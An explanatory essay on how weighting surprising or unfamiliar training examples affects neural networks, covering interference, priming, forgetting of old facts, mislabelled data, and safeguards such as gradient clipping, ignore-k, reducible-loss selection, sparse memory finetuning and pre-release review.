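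Faster updates also correct a system's errors sooner. Suppose a new scanner makes a classifier's estimates too high, and each labelled image removes 1% of the remaining error. It takes 69 images to halve the error. If surprise raises the correction to 10% per image, it takes seven. At ten labelled images a day, the error halves within a day instead of a week. This helps only if the classifier keeps learning after its release and someone supplies the right diagnoses.

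Even then, a larger update can improve only later answers, because the classifier has already given its answer for the first image from the new scanner. For that first image, any benefit has to come from earlier training, for instance because more weight on rare scanners taught the network to rely on features that all scanners share. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Replay and group weights act on examples already in the data. Liakoni and colleagues drew every change in their simulations from a prior that the ideal learner knew, and the long documents in the main tests of Titans and ATLAS differed from the training data more in length than in kind.

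Researchers could test this idea by again removing every strong tropical cyclone from a weather model's training data, then giving extra weight to the strongest ones that remain. If the retrained model forecast the missing storms better than one trained without the extra weight, weighting rare examples would have helped with inputs outside the training data. If it only got better at moderate storms, the benefit would be limited to inputs that are rare but familiar.

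## Why might learning more from unfamiliar inputs make behaviour less predictable?

A larger update to correct the answer to one example also changes answers to other inputs, because all inputs pass through the same parameters. Researchers call this *interference*. It can be useful, as when learning about one new scanner improves diagnoses from similar scanners, but it makes a system less predictable when nobody can say beforehand which other answers will change.

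The evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers have measured the side effects of ordinary training on surprising material and, in one experiment, the effect of ignoring surprising words. The Titans and ATLAS experiments used rules that learn more from surprises, but measured test scores rather than changes in unrelated behaviour.

### The arithmetic of one update

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 on a very surprising example and 0.9 on an expected one, cross-entropy loss already makes the gradient on the right answer's logit about ten times as large for the surprising example. Weighting each example by −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, makes that gradient about 650 times as large.

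Those figures describe a single logit. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the measured size of the gradient across all of a language model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p during reinforcement learning, so the tenfold gap also applies to the whole model.

The effect on another input depends on a second gradient. After a step on example x, the loss on a different input x′ changes by approximately

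−η · w(x) · ⟨∇L(x), ∇L(x′)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the *dot product*, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version of this formula for a language model's predictions.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of (2, 1) on the training example. If another input has a gradient of (1, 0), the dot product is 2 and one training step lowers that input's loss by 0.02. If its gradient is (−1, 0), the loss rises by 0.02, and if it is (1, −2), the loss doesn't change. Giving the training example a weight of 7 increases the size of the first two changes to 0.14 and leaves the third at zero. To a first approximation, weighting amplifies existing interference, good or bad, but doesn't create any.

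The approximation gets worse as steps get larger because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. One result is that the order of the examples matters more. A learner that starts at 0 and moves 5% of the way towards each observation ends at 1.475 if it receives 10 and then 20, and at 1.45 if it receives 20 first. A learner that moves 50% of the way ends at 12.5 or 10, respectively, so making the steps ten times as large increases the difference due to order a hundredfold, from 0.025 to 2.5.

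Many large models train with *Adam*, a variant of gradient descent that partly offsets this effect. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Suppose a parameter gets the same gradient at every step, except for one step where the gradient is 650 times as large. With Adam's usual settings, the large gradient moves the parameter only about 32 times as far as a normal one. But it stays in the running average, so the ordinary examples that follow at first move the parameter only about 5% as far as before. After about 5,000 steps, they still have only half their normal effect.

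### Do unfamiliar inputs share gradients with familiar ones?

Researchers have measured the overlap between gradients mainly in image classifiers. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then compared its gradients for digits with its gradients for the letters M, N, U, V and A, which it had never seen. They divided the dot product of each pair of gradients by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity between letters and digits was uniformly low, which suggests that a training step on the letter M would hardly change the network's answers about digits.

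Some OOD detectors rely on the same property. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) observe that a trained classifier's gradients for familiar images lie close to a few directions associated with its classes. Their detector flags an image if too little of its gradient lies along those directions, and *GradOrth* (2023) uses a similar test. Among familiar images, gradients overlap strongly within a class and weakly between classes, so learning from a picture of a cat mostly affects how the classifier responds to other pictures of cats.

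These results are evidence against the fear that learning from something strange will disrupt everything else. However, the similarity score doesn't measure the length of the gradients, which weighting changes. If a weighted gradient is 100 times as long as usual, a similarity of 0.05 gives it five times the effect of an ordinary gradient with a similarity of 1.

Low overlap with familiar inputs is also weak evidence of low overlap with other unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with six ReLU units, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit switched on only above x = 2, so training never adjusted it. Suppose the network later learns from an input of 3 and raises that unit's output weight by 0.1. The change raises the output by 0.1 at x = 3 and by 0.3 at x = 5, but has no effect on any original input, so testing on the original data would not reveal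 it.

### Vermilion sand

Learning one odd text can change a language model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this *priming* in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They studied it with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. One fantastical text about hurricanes ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

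The researchers inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, where it replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive updates. They then gave the model openings of other sentences on the same theme, such as one about the usual colour of sand. The *priming score* is the keyword's probability after learning divided by its probability before, averaged over these openings. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 for one opening and doesn't change for another, the score is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5.

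After learning the hurricane text, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" to describe sand and human skin. Of eight measurements made before learning, the best predictor of this spread to unrelated contexts, called priming, was the probability the model gave to the keyword in the text. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, 20 updates apart, were enough for the pattern to appear.

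A word with a low probability has more room to rise, which could produce such a pattern by itself. But the pattern also appeared among texts for the same keyword, which had the same starting probability in the test sentences for all of them. Priming also fell when the researchers reworded texts to make the keyword less surprising, which is further evidence that surprise is a cause. The score can still exaggerate the practical effect. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 scores 100 but almost never appears.

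Priming was much weaker when the test sentences had a different theme from the text, such as jobs instead of colours. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Priming rose along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

All these models learned by ordinary training, without novelty weights. If a keyword has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a weight of −log p would be about 7, so one weighted presentation might have the effect of seven ordinary ones. Since three ordinary presentations are enough for priming, a single weighted one might be too. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the Adam optimizer could make the real effect smaller.

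### Stranger text can do less

An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), suggests that priming doesn't simply increase with strangeness. The researchers taught models five invented facts, each in about 200 different wordings. One was that mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago. Afterwards, a model used the number 79 in statements about how fast mammals run and how far they travelled.

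The researchers also tested scrambled versions of the invented facts and sensible text with the same keywords. Both primed the model much less than the invented facts did, and the model forgot both much sooner. Scrambled text probably has less effect because it contains no consistent link between a keyword and its context. Five facts are a small sample, but the result suggests a problem with surprise weighting. Nearly every word of a scrambled text is improbable, so the rule would give a lot of weight to text that teaches nothing.

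This study also comes closest to comparing gradients in a large model. The total update from learning an invented fact had a similarity of only 0.003 to the update from the main fine-tuning task, compared with 0.88 between two successive rounds of learning the same fact. The researchers conclude that the fact hardly interfered with the task. Yet the same kind of fact changed what the model wrote about mammals, so an update can overlap little with a broad task and still have large effects on a few questions.

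### New facts against old ones

Learning new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other questions it had answered correctly before. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left those facts out of training, accuracy ended at about 96%.

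*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported a link between learning unknown facts and hallucinating. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and did best when they had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Developers can therefore avoid some of the damage by stopping training early. Giving unknown facts extra weight would make models learn them sooner, leaving less time to stop before the damage occurs.

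Kaplan and colleagues considered several explanations, including that the model might be running out of capacity or learning to answer whether or not it knows. The second resembles a finding by Kang, Wallace and colleagues that models copy the style of answers to unfamiliar questions. To test these ideas, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned every fact in both cases. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but learning places with codes never lowered it by more than 4. Neither explanation predicts such a large difference.

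The researchers then made the realistic names gradually less realistic by replacing parts of them with code, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each type.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

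In their explanation, the model acts as a memory that links its internal representation of a place to a country. If one training step raises the logit for Greece by 1 when the question is about Bergadena, it also raises the logit for Greece when the question is about Milan, in proportion to how much the two places' representations overlap. An overlap of 0.7 gives a rise of 0.7. Enough such steps can push Greece ahead of Italy as the answer for Milan. This explanation predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the exact amounts.

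In this account, an old fact is more likely to be forgotten when m/(η√(S/d)) is smaller, where m is the old answer's lead over its closest rival, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. Giving every new fact a weight of 4 would have the same effect as multiplying η by 4, which increases forgetting as much as learning 16 times as many new facts. The study did not test such weights, so this is a prediction of the theory.

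Random codes are more novel than realistic names such as "Bergadena", but the answers are similarly surprising because the model has no prior information about the country in either case. A rule based on novelty would therefore put most weight on the codes, which do little harm. A rule based on surprise would also strengthen learning about the realistic names, which do much more harm.

### Removing the most surprising words

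*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to testing surprise weighting, but it tests the reverse, having a model learn less from words where it confidently expected something else. In a pilot experiment, the researchers ignored the loss on words that ranked in the bottom 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave the correct word. This almost eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

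The paper attributes the damage from such words to their very large gradients, but gradient size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the correct word has a probability of 0.001, the logit gradient is only about 1.4 times as large when the model puts the remaining probability on one other word as when it spreads it over a thousand. A confident model also has more existing knowledge to lose. The surprise measure of Faraji and colleagues increases with a learner's commitment to its belief, so a learning rule based on it would give extra weight to the words that this experiment removed.

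Ignoring these words has an obvious cost. If a model is confident and wrong, they are the words that would correct it.

### Narrow training with wide effects

New training data can affect words that it doesn't contain. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) finds that when language models train further on new text, forgetting concentrates in the output parameters for words the new text rarely uses. Each time a model learns to predict one word, cross-entropy slightly lowers the logits of all the others. A word that never appears gets only these small downward pushes, which the Adam optimizer rescales into full-sized steps. Further training on entirely Korean text could therefore make a model worse at English.

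The experiments covered models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Changing how the optimiser treated those updates removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, so the mechanism accounts for much of it.

Useful training can also do this kind of damage. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 ordinary examples of following instructions. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's responses 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training. But the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a separate set of facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak. A developer who measured only how well the model followed instructions would have missed this drop.

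*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that models make overconfident guesses about people they have never read about. Fine-tuning on the correct facts takes many steps to undo that confidence, and existing knowledge degrades in the meantime. Mixing in old examples only partly helps. The effects may extend beyond facts, since the studies that Brown and Young cite found worrying behaviour after further training on a new objective. But none of these experiments shows whether novelty weights would broaden the effects.

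### When a surprise is a mistake

The Bayesian formula for learning more from surprises assumes that an odd observation may signal a lasting change. For example, a friend who usually takes 30 minutes to walk to a coffee shop took only 10, and there was an 86% chance that a new bridge had changed her route. The best estimate of her usual time then drops to about 13 minutes. If an odd observation is more likely to be a one-off error, the best learner learns less from it.

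Suppose instead that no bridge is coming, but 1% of the time her phone records a random number between 0 and 60. A reading of 10 minutes is just as surprising as before, and the same calculation gives an 86% chance that the phone made a mistake. After 50 earlier walks, the best estimate falls only from 30 minutes to about 29.95. The learner can't tell from surprise alone which response is right. A second 10-minute reading the next day would be evidence for the bridge, but a rule that weights each example as it arrives will already have weighted the first.

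Wrong labels in a training set are errors of this kind. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays are labelled with the wrong diagnosis, and a classifier always gives the true diagnosis a probability of 95%, the wrong labels contribute 28% of the total gradient size on the labelled answers' logits in ordinary training, and 96% when each example is weighted by −log p. If the classifier improves to 99%, those shares rise to 67% and 99.9%, so with this weighting a good classifier would learn almost entirely from the wrong labels.

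Outsiders who can add material to the training data can also supply surprising examples on purpose.

Random events cause a similar problem for agents that seek surprise. The best prediction for a fair coin is a 50% chance of heads, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Suppose an agent's prediction error in a maze starts at 1 and halves with each visit. From the fourth visit on, the coin gives a larger curiosity reward than the maze. Prioritised replay has the same weakness, since an experience with a random reward keeps a large error no matter how often the agent replays it.

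A bonus based on counting visits would wear off for the coin, which has only two outcomes, but perhaps not for a television showing static.

### Learning from one's own guesses

*Test-time adaptation* means updating a model on the inputs it receives in use. A classifier in a new hospital may have no correct diagnoses to learn from, so some adaptation methods train it to become more confident in its own predictions, but this can fail badly.

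Suppose a new scanner produces 100 images, and the classifier gives 60 of them a 60% chance of pneumonia and the other 40 a 40% chance. Suppose also that adaptation changes only a bias that all the images share. Each image pushes the bias towards its more likely answer, and the 60 outweigh the 40, so the probability of pneumonia rises for every image. Once the other 40 pass 50%, all 100 push in the same direction. The classifier ends up diagnosing pneumonia in everyone with almost complete confidence, which is a nearly perfect result by the measure it was trained on.

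Researchers call this failure *collapse*. Giving extra weight to the least familiar images would be risky here, because the classifier's guesses about them are probably its worst and it isn't given the right answers.

### Do the weights matter in a very large network?

Another argument is that weighting makes little difference in the end. Many parameter settings fit a large network's training data equally well, and in some cases training ends at the same one however the examples are weighted.

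A model might have three parameters, a, b and c, with one training example that requires a + c = 3 and another that requires b + c = 3. Many values satisfy both, such as a = b = 0 and c = 3. But if all three parameters start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at a = b = 1 and c = 2, even if the second example has 100 times the weight of the first. This happens because every update moves the parameters along the gradients of the two examples, and only one point they can reach this way fits both.

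The weights do affect the path the model takes during training. If the second example has 100 times the weight, the model fits it first and reaches roughly a = 0, b = 1.5 and c = 1.5. If training stopped there, the weighting would have made a clear difference. The result is exact only for linear models with squared error and fixed weights, but it suggests that weighting may have little lasting effect on a large network that trains until it fits every example.

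That is somewhat reassuring for a classifier that goes through a fixed set of images hundreds of times, but it is much less relevant to a language model that trains on most of its text only a few times, or to a system that keeps learning in use. The priming experiments needed no more than 40 updates, and the model in the 2024 study retained the invented facts for 10,000 steps after it was last trained on them.

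## Can a system learn from unfamiliar inputs without the side effects?

Several methods reduce the side effects of learning from surprising material, and some preserve most of what the system learns. These methods limit the update, change the training data, confine the update to part of the system, or delay it until people have checked it.

### Limiting the update

*Gradient clipping* sets a maximum length for the gradient. If a gradient is longer than the maximum, the training program shrinks it to that length but keeps its direction. With a maximum of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping adds almost no computation, and developers routinely use it to keep training stable.

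Gradient clipping shrinks the intended change and the side effects by the same factor, so it can't remove one without the other. It can also cancel novelty weighting. If a gradient has length 1, multiplying it by a weight of 7 and then clipping it to length 1 leaves it unchanged.

Programs usually clip the average gradient of a batch, and a surprising example can still dominate that average. Suppose seven ordinary examples each have a gradient of (1, 0) and a surprising one has (0, 49). The average is (0.875, 6.125), and clipping it to a length of 1 gives about (0.14, 0.99). Clipping each gradient before averaging would give (0.875, 0.125), but processing each gradient separately takes more computation.

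In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1 in all their experiments. When they trained every parameter of a small language model on medical exam questions, its accuracy on trivia fell from 25.6% to 16.3%. Clipping didn't prevent the drop, though it may have reduced it.

Sun and colleagues, who studied priming, found a more selective method by accident. They had kept only the largest 15% of the parameter changes from learning a text, and both the learning and the priming remained. When they kept the next-largest 15% instead, priming fell. This led them to try *ignore-k*, which discards the largest changes and keeps the rest. After 20 updates, it restores the earlier values of the 8% of parameters that changed the most.

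Ignore-k lowered the priming score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2 XS, about 70% in Gemma 2B and about 50% in Llama 7B. The researchers describe memorisation of the text as intact or largely intact in all three, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding only 4% of the changes reduced priming mildly.

Nobody knows why ignore-k works. A useful fact should affect some answers beyond the text it came from, but the memorisation score measured only whether the keyword had become more likely in the original text. Priming also correlated with a measure of whether a model could recall the keyword after learning a rearranged version of the text, so a method that suppresses priming might suppress some useful generalisation too.

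### Making a text less abrupt

Sun and colleagues also tried changing the text before training. In *stepping-stone* rewriting, a language model adds explanation and a closely related word before the surprising keyword. For example, one text gave the main colour of a ripe banana as vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange instead of yellow, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate name, which makes the keyword much easier to predict.

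The researchers used stepping stones to rewrite the four texts that had caused the most priming for each of the 12 keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in both Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some improvement was likely by chance because the researchers chose the worst cases, but ordinary rewording and adding each text's logical consequences both reduced priming less than the stepping stones did.

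The score tracked only the keyword, so it would have missed any new tendency to describe sand as "red-orange". Rewriting also relies on a second model to preserve the meaning, and this is hardest to check when the original claim is strange.

### Choosing examples that can teach something

A mislabeled example and a valuable new one can both produce a high loss. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them using a small helper model trained on other data. An example's *reducible loss* is the main model's current loss minus the helper's loss. If the helper's loss is also high, the answer probably can't be learned from similar examples.

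Suppose a classifier has a loss of 4.0 on a mislabelled X-ray, 3.0 on a correctly labelled but uncommon one and 0.1 on an ordinary one. The helper's losses on the same images are 3.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the helper's losses from the classifier's gives reducible losses of 0.1, 2.5 and 0, so the program trains on the uncommon image. Selecting by the classifier's loss alone would pick the mislabelled one.

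In the experiments, the program scored a large random batch and trained on the top-scoring tenth. On CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the labels scrambled, selecting by loss reached 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 91% for selecting by reducible loss. Selecting by loss reached 90% with clean labels, so the scrambled labels caused the drop. On over a million clothing photographs from the web, with many natural labelling errors, selecting by loss reached 65%, ordinary training 70% and selecting by reducible loss 72%.

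Reducible loss has a serious drawback for unfamiliar inputs, because the helper may not have seen anything like them either. If the helper's loss on the uncommon X-ray were 2.9 instead of 0.5, the reducible loss would be 0.1, the same as for the mislabelled one. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which a fifth of the categories supplied most of the images. Compared with random selection, they got slightly fewer images from the rare categories when they selected by reducible loss, and more when they selected by loss alone.

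That suits their goal of accuracy on ordinary test data. For a system meant to handle rare cases, they suggest training the helper on data in which all groups are well represented. A hospital with a new scanner would then have to label some of the scanner's images before the method could identify the others as worth learning.

*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to replay. The same subtraction should help an agent that keeps replaying coin tosses, since a helper can't predict the next toss either.

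### Separating fast and slow memory

A system can store surprising material quickly without changing the parameters that produce its other answers. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) tests this with DINOv2, an existing image network whose parameters stay frozen. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers. A small predictor tries to reconstruct the full list from a partly hidden version, and its error measures surprise. If the error passes a threshold, the system saves the list. During a later "sleep" phase, it replays the saved lists to train a linear classifier.

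The test presented 1,000 ImageNet categories in 50 groups of 20, then measured accuracy on the five oldest groups. With full replay, the classifier scored 83.7%. Storing only surprising examples gave 84.2% at half the storage, and keeping three examples per category gave 78.8%. A classifier that replayed only the last five groups scored 41.2%. This was worse than the 65.8% that a classifier with no replay scored in a separate run, apparently because replaying recent categories displaced the old ones.

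Mouchon calls the system a proof of concept. These results come from single runs, so the surprise gate's half-point advantage could be chance. He claims only that the gate saves space. Replay prevented the forgetting. The frozen network also limits what the system can learn, because the linear classifier can't separate new kinds of object if the network produces the same features for them. DINOv2 had already been trained on a very large image collection, which probably included many of the "new" categories.

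A second version stores facts for a frozen language model to look up. It recalled 99.2% of 50 facts after the fast store had been emptied and the conversation cleared. Sun and colleagues found some independent support for keeping facts outside the parameters. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put a surprising text in the prompt instead of training on it. But Mouchon's system instructs the model to favor a stored fact over its existing knowledge, so a false entry would override a correct answer.

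*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to choose which past examples a language model should replay. It stores the examples with the highest average surprise per token, up to 2% of the data, and mixes them into training on later tasks. It also adds two sets of parameters to the model. The fast set learns by gradient descent. The slow set produces the answers, and after each step it moves a small fraction of the way towards the fast set. If that fraction is 0.5%, a change in the fast set that lasts one step barely affects the slow set, but one that lasts 200 steps moves it 63% of the way.

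The researchers report accuracy up to 5 points above earlier methods on a long sequence of tasks, but they also cite two earlier comparisons in which storing surprising examples worked worse than storing random ones. Mislabelled examples may explain part of the difference, since a store of the most surprising examples will also collect them.

### Changing only a few parameters

Interference is hard to avoid when a model uses most of its parameters for every token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a *memory layer*, a table with a million slots. The model reads only about a hundred of these slots for each token.

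Updating every slot that a batch reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot the score

(its share of the batch's reads) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of batches that read the slot, out of N batches of ordinary text. They updated only the top-scoring slots, usually 500 of them when teaching single facts. With N = 1,000, a slot that gets 1% of the reads but also appears in 999 ordinary batches scores 0.00001. A slot that gets 0.1% of the reads and appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.0046. Here, unfamiliarity determines where the model learns instead of how large the update is.

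The researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested them on a different set of questions. Scores fell by 89% when training changed every parameter and by 71% with *LoRA*, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. Scores fell by 11% with sparse updates, for the same amount of new learning. The sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used Adam, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three used Adam.

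Gupta and colleagues got a less favourable result when they added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions with four options each. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
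| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| All parameters | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse updates preserved old knowledge, but the model learned only about half as much. The study didn't compare the methods at equal levels of learning, so LoRA might also have forgotten less if its training had stopped at 36.9%. The sparse result also depended on a new scoring rule, which used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a slot's use in the batch and its normal use. With Lin and colleagues' rule, the same set-up gained only 0.2 points on the exam.

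An earlier paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar divergence rule on two collections of questions. The rule caused slightly more forgetting than the older rule on one and made learning more stable on the other. The same four researchers wrote both papers and used small versions of the same model in both, so it is too early to say which rule is better.

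### Reviewing changes before release

A developer can also leave the released system unchanged and use unfamiliar inputs to train the next version. For the pneumonia classifier, staff could collect X-rays that an OOD detector flagged or that radiologists diagnosed differently from the classifier. Two radiologists would label each X-ray, and engineers would retrain a copy of the classifier on them. They would then test the copy on the new cases, on images from the old scanners and on images of patients unlike those in the new data.

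Extra weight is much safer if radiologists check the labels first, because mislabeled images would otherwise dominate training. These images would be among those with the highest loss, so radiologists could find most of them by checking a small part of the collection.

The tests must be large to reveal small side effects. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 images typically varies by about one percentage point by chance, which could hide a real loss of the same size. Tests also reveal only the side effects people think to look for. After training a language model on the hurricane text, few people would think to ask it about sand. Developers can narrow the search by measuring keyword probabilities before training. They could then rewrite texts whose keywords are very improbable, or test related topics more thoroughly.

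The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit planned updates for review in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects might be. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again each time. The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version is dated August 18, 2025 (National Law Review).

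Retraining a classifier for a new scanner could fit such a plan if the manufacturer specified the data and tests in advance. A plan would be harder to write for a classifier that changed after every surprising patient. A plan also has to list the changes it covers, so updating the classifier for a disease nobody foresaw might still require a new application.

### Speed and scale

The safeguards differ most in how long they delay learning. Clipping and ignore-k add little computation, while review can take weeks. Reducible loss adds computation to each training step, because the program has to score ten candidates for every example it trains on. If scoring an example takes a third as long as training on it, the scoring adds about 3.3 times the computation of an ordinary step. But on the clothing photographs, the method needed so many fewer steps that it matched ordinary training's best accuracy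 with 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for the helper.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Scale of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Slower learning from surprises | Routine in large models, mainly for stability |
| Ignore-k | A saved copy of the parameters and a cut-off to tune | Language models up to 7 billion parameters, plus PaLM 2 XS |
| Stepping-stone rewriting | A second model must rewrite each text | The same models as ignore-k |
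| Reducible loss | A helper model and extra scoring | Small and medium-sized classifiers |
| Surprise-gated store | New material must wait for replay | A linear classifier on frozen image networks |
| Sparse updates | Extra memory layers and sometimes less learning | Language models up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Offline review | Expert labels and a delay before release | Depends on the product |

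Apart from clipping, the methods that change how a model learns have been tested only on models far smaller than the largest language models. Sun and colleagues also tested ignore-k and stepping stones on ordinary training, without novelty weights. The larger updates that novelty weights produce might need a different cut-off for ignore-k or more rewriting for stepping stones.

Review is the best protection against a wrong label, but it can't help an agent whose task changes while it is working. That agent could store what it learns in a temporary memory, as Titans does. A mistake could still spoil the current task, but clearing the memory would keep the mistake from affecting the next one.
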